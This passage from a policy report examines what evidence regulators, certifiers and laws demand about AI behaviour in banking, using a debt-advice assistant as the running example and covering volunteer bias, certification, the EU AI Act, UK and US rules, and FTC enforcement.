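The firms in these trials had agreed to let someone examine their systems. AI Live Testing is even more selective, accepting only firms with a mature proof of concept that are close to launch. This excludes firms that gave up earlier and firms that launched without consulting anyone. Staff who fill in an application to a regulator probably also keep better records than average.

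Relying on volunteers can make AI look much safer than it is. Suppose 100 firms run debt assistants, and 20 of the assistants often give wrong advice. Half of the 80 firms with good assistants volunteer for a trial, but only two of the 20 with bad ones do. Two of the 42 volunteers, or about 5%, have a bad assistant, compared with 20% of all the firms. Even if testers examined all 42 perfectly, they would underestimate the share of bad assistants by about three-quarters.

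Selection can also favor riskier systems. A firm may apply because its system is unusually difficult to test, or because it wants help with a known problem. AI agents that make payments, one of the uses in the FCA's second group, are probably riskier than the average tool in a bank. Assuming that volunteers are better than everyone else is therefore not enough to correct the results.

The FCA said it might admit more firms than planned if this made the range of uses more representative. A wider range would help the regulator learn about different technologies, but the firms would still be volunteers. Supervisors could better estimate how customer-facing chatbots behave by choosing 30 firms at random from those that have one and asking each for a sample of 200 conversations. They can already require the firms they regulate to provide information. Judging all 6,000 conversations at ten minutes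 each would take 1,000 hours.

### Could a certificate carry the results further?

A trial mostly informs the people who took part. With certification, an independent body checks a system against a standard, so buyers and customers can rely on its verdict without repeating the test. The British government's plan for a voluntary scheme to assess vendors' AI has a similar purpose.

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that the market currently gives companies too little reason to make AI trustworthy. They draw on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims. Suppose two vendors offer the bank a debt assistant, and one has spent £2 million on trials with real customers. If both vendors advertise "responsible AI", the careful one will have trouble charging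 more. If it published its results, any weaknesses they revealed could help its competitors or invite lawsuits.

Investors seem to have the same difficulty. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

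The researchers compared ten existing laws, standards, benchmarks and labels. None got their highest rating for showing a system's real-world impact, and only the Swiss Digital Trust Label got it for giving buyers a clear signal. They argue that a company could meet the main standards for managing AI while selling a product that has no measurable benefit for anyone. They worked from documents and did not test whether certified systems behave better than uncertified ones.

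Their proposed certificate would cover deployed systems instead of models alone. It would require continued evidence collection after launch and, at its higher levels, proof of benefit. They take the idea of levels from LEED, an American rating system for green buildings, which lets a building earn a certificate without excelling at everything. This would be safe for the bank only with firm minimums. Otherwise, good marks for privacy and transparency could offset wrong advice to customers with a mental illness.

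They also want results that buyers can compare. This conflicts with IMDA's conclusion that each use needs its own definition of fairness. One grade for both a debt assistant and a tool that screens CVs would have to leave out most of what matters in either. A certificate for debt assistants alone could test every assistant for the same things, such as whether customers learn about every form of relief open to them. Narrow certificates would cost more to develop, but the bank would learn more from one.

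To judge behaviour, a certifier would need conversations with real customers, the policy in force at the time, and a log of changes to the system. The vendor doesn't have the bank's conversations, and the bank can't inspect the vendor's model, so the certificate should state which parts of the system the certifier examined.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, and recommend independent oversight and regular checks that certifiers agree with one another. They don't say who would pay the certifiers. If vendors choose and pay them, a certifier that fails many products may lose business to a more lenient one.

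Pollution control provides good evidence on how to make outside audits more truthful. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. An AI scheme could copy all three changes by charging every vendor the same fee, assigning certifiers by lottery and having other people re-mark a sample of the conversations each certifier marked. The re-marking would be more open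 to dispute, because wrong advice is harder to measure than emissions.

A voluntary certificate attracts vendors that expect to pass. The bank therefore learns little from the absence of one, because the vendor might have failed, feared failing, or been too small to afford the process. Large buyers can change this by requiring certification. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe how SOC 2, a voluntary American standard for protecting customer data, became close to compulsory once big companies required it from suppliers. Governments can also create demand, and Connecticut passed a law in 2026 to set up a pilot for independent verification of AI systems. If the ten largest British banks refused to buy a debt assistant without a certificate, vendors with weak products would have to apply too, and they would have more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

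**Updates.** Papakonstantinou and colleagues treat trustworthiness as something a system must keep demonstrating, but they give no rule for when an update should invalidate a certificate. Suppose certification takes three months and starts on the day a model version is released. If the vendor offers that version for a year, the certificate can cover at most the remaining nine months.

As with the bank's own approvals, the certifier could allow small changes within agreed limits but suspend the certificate when the model is replaced, until it has examined the new results. Customers would rarely read these conditions, so the bank's website should show the suspension on the day the model changes, even if the assistant is still answering questions about balances.

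## Do laws and standards ask for evidence of behaviour or of process?

A certificate would be voluntary, but laws, supervisors and formal standards also determine what the bank has to show. Depending on which apply, the bank may need a document such as a risk assessment, a procedure such as a way to shut the assistant down, a test result from before launch, or a measurement from live use.

A process rule covers how a firm works, such as "review the assistant every quarter". An outcome rule covers what happens to people, such as "give at least 95% of customers correct information". Many laws and standards contain some of both, but they usually leave the firm to choose the outcome threshold, which is 95% in this example.

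### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main testing and monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. An assistant that only explains debts probably falls outside this category. But if the bank opened a branch in Ireland and used the assistant there to judge whether customers could afford new credit, the assistant would be high-risk. The bank would count as its provider because it built the assistant and runs it under its own name.

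Article 9 would require the bank to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep this work up to date. The bank would also have to test the assistant before launch against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. Under Article 15, the assistant would need an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life, and the bank would have to state the accuracy level in the instructions for use. Article 72 would require the bank to collect and analyse data on the assistant's performance after launch, to check that the assistant still met the Act's requirements.

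Together, the three articles cover all four kinds of evidence. If the bank declared 97% accuracy and its live samples showed 88%, a regulator would have a specific failure to investigate. But the Act contains no figure for "appropriate" accuracy, so a bank that declared 80% and achieved it could argue that it had complied.

The duties will also start later than planned. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates apply directly to Articles 9 and 15. They also affect Article 72, which is in a different chapter, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define those systems start on the same dates. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay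 in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks would still have to tell customers about chatbots from August 2026.

High-risk systems already in use on the start date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the bank launched its credit assistant in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design, it could avoid the new duties indefinitely. Even if a rise in interest rates brought in harder questions and doubled the assistant's error rate, the duties would not apply because the design would be the same.

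### The standards behind the Act

The legislators gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Without a standard, each provider has to argue separately that its tests are good enough, and regulators have to compare arguments that may have little in common.

European standards bodies write "harmonised" standards to support the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each standard against the law before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities start by assuming that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

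The first such standard, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), from Estonia's standards body EVS, describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle.

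*First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, a notice from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes EN 18286 as turning legal requirements into verifiable processes, and says this means stronger safeguards for consumers. That may prove true, but an auditor who verifies the processes will not have observed whether consumers are better protected. The bank could follow an excellent procedure for approving changes to its assistant and still approve a bad change.

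Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are meant to follow. The draft cybersecurity standard, CEN's *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026. To test accuracy, the bank might use benchmarks from a suite such as COMPL-AI, but meeting them would not give it a presumption of conformity.

Openness in standard-setting matters because the people who write an accuracy standard may also influence how many wrong answers are acceptable, and a debt charity can't object to that limit if it hasn't seen the draft. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

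The Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires, according to the law firm Steptoe. It must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. Firms that wait for the guidance will have little time to set up a way of sampling and marking conversations.

### Two voluntary frameworks

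ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To be certified, the bank would need an AI policy, risk assessments, studies of how its systems might affect people, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. It would also have to decide what to measure, and keep the results.

Because each firm chooses its own measures and targets, one certified bank's assistant could misinform 1% of customers and another's 15%. Both certificates would be accurate, since they cover how each bank manages AI, not how any one system behaves. The second bank's audits might eventually expose the problem, but only if the bank had chosen to measure how often its assistant gives wrong information.

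NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) gives more attention to behaviour. Under "measure", one of its four parts, organisations should demonstrate how a system performs in conditions similar to those in which it will be used, and monitor its behaviour in production. The framework does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, and it leaves much of the method to organisations. A later NIST review found no trusted standards for monitoring.

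### Britain's existing rules

British financial regulators rely mainly on rules that they did not write for AI. In January 2026, the Treasury Committee said it was not confident that the financial system was prepared for a major AI incident, according to Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services*. The committee called for practical guidance by the end of the year, and the FCA later published its examples of good and poor practice in October.

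The Consumer Duty is closer to an outcome rule than most AI-specific instruments. Firms must monitor the outcomes their customers receive, look for groups that fare worse, and fix problems. Their boards must review the results at least once a year. The bank therefore has to find out whether customers with a mental illness get worse information, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it. But the Duty does not set an acceptable gap or a sample size. One rule can therefore cover both mortgages and chatbots, but firms are left unsure whether 90% accuracy is enough.

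The FCA took the same approach to agents in November 2026. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. Firms and their senior managers remain responsible even when a vendor supplies the system.

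The bank could use a diagram to explain the assistant's autonomy, but evidence of how controls work under stress should come from a test, such as a rehearsal of running without the vendor's model. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that firms' existing duties to monitor customer outcomes and take remedial action apply.

Firms should also prepare for customers who send their own agents. The bank would have to establish that it was dealing with an agent, what the customer had allowed it to do, and how the customer could get help if something went wrong. Measurement would also be harder, because the bank's assistant might explain debt advice perfectly to an agent that then reports only the size of the monthly payment to the customer. The transcript would pass, so the bank would also have to check what reached the customer.

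Larger banks have further rules from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness. Its principles on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The principles cover five subjects: identifying models and classifying their risk, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the damage from a weak model.

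SS1/23 requires evidence of both process and behaviour, because banks have to test their models and monitor how they perform. But the PRA's main concern is whether a bank stays financially sound. A model that overestimates loan repayments could threaten a bank's solvency, whereas an assistant that leaves out debt advice could harm thousands of people with little effect on the bank's capital. The bank might therefore give the assistant a low risk rating under SS1/23 but still need to monitor it closely under the Consumer Duty.

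### America's gap for generative AI

American supervisors have excluded systems like the bank's assistant from their guidance on model risk. In their previous guidance, SR 11-7 (2011), they asked banks to check a model's design, monitor it in use, and compare its outputs with what later happened. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. The OCC, which regulates national banks, issued the same guidance as *Model Risk Management* (2026). It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

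The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in American Banker). It still applies to other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A large American bank would therefore have guidance for a statistical model that predicts which borrowers will miss a payment, but not for a language model that then talks to those borrowers.

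One argument for the exclusion is that methods designed for a model that produces one number may not suit one that produces conversations. British firms made a similar complaint to the Bank of England. Applying those methods to a chatbot could produce a long validation report that reveals little about its advice.

The exclusion also matters less because the guidance has limited force even for the models it covers. According to the accounting firm KPMG, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they will when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Those laws still apply to generative AI. The agencies also plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI. Until they issue something more specific, each bank has to choose its own tests.

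### How medical regulators use evidence from live use

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017), which covers diagnostic software and equipment such as pacemakers, has more detailed rules on evidence from use. Manufacturers must collect data on a device's performance and safety throughout its life. For higher-risk devices, they must also update a safety report at least once a year that includes an estimate of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often. A regulator can then distinguish 40 faults among 1,000 patients from 40 among a million.

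Manufacturers must also report any statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of incidents that could affect the balance between a device's benefits and risks, even if no single incident is serious. They must specify in advance how often they expect incidents to occur and how they will detect a rise.

The bank could adopt a similar rule. Suppose it expects 3% of customers to get wrong information, and staff check 400 random conversations a month. They should find about 12 errors. If the true rate stayed at 3%, they would find 20 or more in only about one month in 50, so the bank could automatically alert the risk committee whenever they do.

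The bank's random sample would avoid a weakness of the medical rule, under which manufacturers learn about many incidents only from reports. Like customers' complaints, these reports miss mistakes that nobody notices.

### When a safety claim becomes evidence

Consumer law can also apply to what companies say about their AI products. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a law specific to AI, and companies need a reasonable basis for factual claims before they advertise them.

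In 2025, the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, and that the developers had trained the underlying model on academic writing. The case depended on how the product behaved on the kind of text customers might give it, so records of approvals and policies would have been a poor defence.

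In 2026, the FTC began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible safety risks. Walker (2026) reported on 30 September, in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, that the agency had confirmed the investigation. In October, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

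The FTC's written demands ran to 50 pages for each company and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Investigators can use the marketing and incident records to compare what a company told the public with what it knew. The demands are not findings that either company broke the law.

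This kind of enforcement is less predictable than a rule that every firm must follow, because the agency chooses whom to investigate. Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had accused AI firms of alarming the public to win rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

Consumer law also works best against specific claims. If the bank's vendor advertises that its model gives correct debt information 97% of the time, someone can test that claim. A claim that the model was "built responsibly" is much harder to disprove, so fear of enforcement could lead vendors to make vaguer promises.

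Even a specific claim needs an agreed meaning. In a comment to the FTC, EFF (2026), a digital rights group, pointed out that in the strictest technical sense, a language model is "accurate" if it matches the statistical patterns of its training text, even though those patterns may not match the truth. EFF also considered the FTC's main measure, whether a product meets consumers' expectations, ill-defined. This is a strong objection to a single accuracy score for a general-purpose model. It is weaker for the bank's assistant, because staff can check the conditions it states for a payment holiday against the bank's policy.

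### Which kind of rule protects people better?

The table shows what each instrument would require, or recommend, for a system within its scope.

| Instrument | Documents and procedures | Tests before use | Measurements from live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Risk management, quality system, monitoring plan | Yes, against thresholds set in advance | Yes, performance over the system's life |
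| EN 18286 | Quality management system | Procedures for testing | Procedures for monitoring |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policy, risk and impact assessments, audits | The firm decides which | The firm decides which |
| NIST framework | Roles, policies, description of risks | Recommended, in realistic conditions | Recommended |
| UK Consumer Duty | Yearly review by the board | Of customer communications, where appropriate | Yes, customers' outcomes, including differences between groups |
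| PRA's SS1/23 | List of models, governance, validation | Yes | Yes, model performance |
| US model-risk guidance | Excludes generative and agentic AI | Excludes them | Excludes them |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Monitoring plan, safety reports | Yes, clinical evaluation | Yes, incidents, trends and extent of use |
| US consumer law | Whatever investigators demand | A reasonable basis for factual claims | If needed to support a claim |

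None of these laws or standards sets a general pass mark for an AI system's behaviour. Even when a firm must measure something in live use, it usually proposes the acceptable level itself, though a regulator may later challenge that level.

Supporters of process rules can point out that they are easy to check and can prevent harm before it happens. An inspector can confirm in an afternoon that a bank has a way to shut its assistant down, and the same requirement makes sense for a hospital. Process rules also suit small firms whose results vary mostly by chance. Suppose a lender serves 60 vulnerable customers a month and must give correct information to 95% of them. An assistant that was right only 90% of the time would still appear to meet the target about one month in seven.

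Some evidence from pollution control suggests that process rules can change results. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied American states that required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. Factories under these rules cut their releases by more than others did. But Bennear could measure this only because factories also had to report their releases. If firms don't measure how their AI behaves, nobody can tell whether process rules for AI are working.

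Outcome rules target the harm itself and let firms choose how to prevent it, but their success depends on how the harm is measured. Volkswagen's diesel cars met American pollution limits in laboratories because software detected the test and turned up the emission controls. On the road, some produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EU now also tests new types of car on the road. An accuracy requirement for AI could fail in the same way if regulators checked it only with prepared questions.

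Measuring outcomes fairly can also require sensitive data, since the bank can't compare customers with and without a mental illness unless it knows who has one. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The 2026 amendments partly address the problem by extending that permission to firms that use those systems and to other AI systems.

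The AI Act, the Medical Device Regulation and SS1/23 combine the two approaches by requiring firms to set up a process for measuring behaviour. The Consumer Duty starts from the outcome and adds a process for reviewing it. A new ban in the AI Act, which took effect on 2 December 2026, connects process and behaviour more closely. It covers AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. General image tools are included if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The amending regulation treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such images. Proof that a provider installed a filter doesn't meet that test on its own, though the word "sufficiently" is open to interpretation.

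Regulators could go further without agreeing on a universal measure of fairness. The FCA could define one measure just for debt assistants, like a certifier that covers only those systems. Each bank would set its own target and publish it with the result, the sample size and the system version. Small lenders could combine several months of results. Banks would still dispute some of the marking, but a bank with a target of 80% would look bad beside a competitor with a target of 95%.

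The bank has a practical reason to collect this evidence before anyone requires it. Staff could use much of the same monthly sample of marked conversations for the Consumer Duty review, the PRA's performance monitoring and, if the Irish branch used the assistant to assess credit, Article 72. They would have to add conversations from Ireland and check the assistant's answers against Irish rules, but would not need a new method for each regulator.
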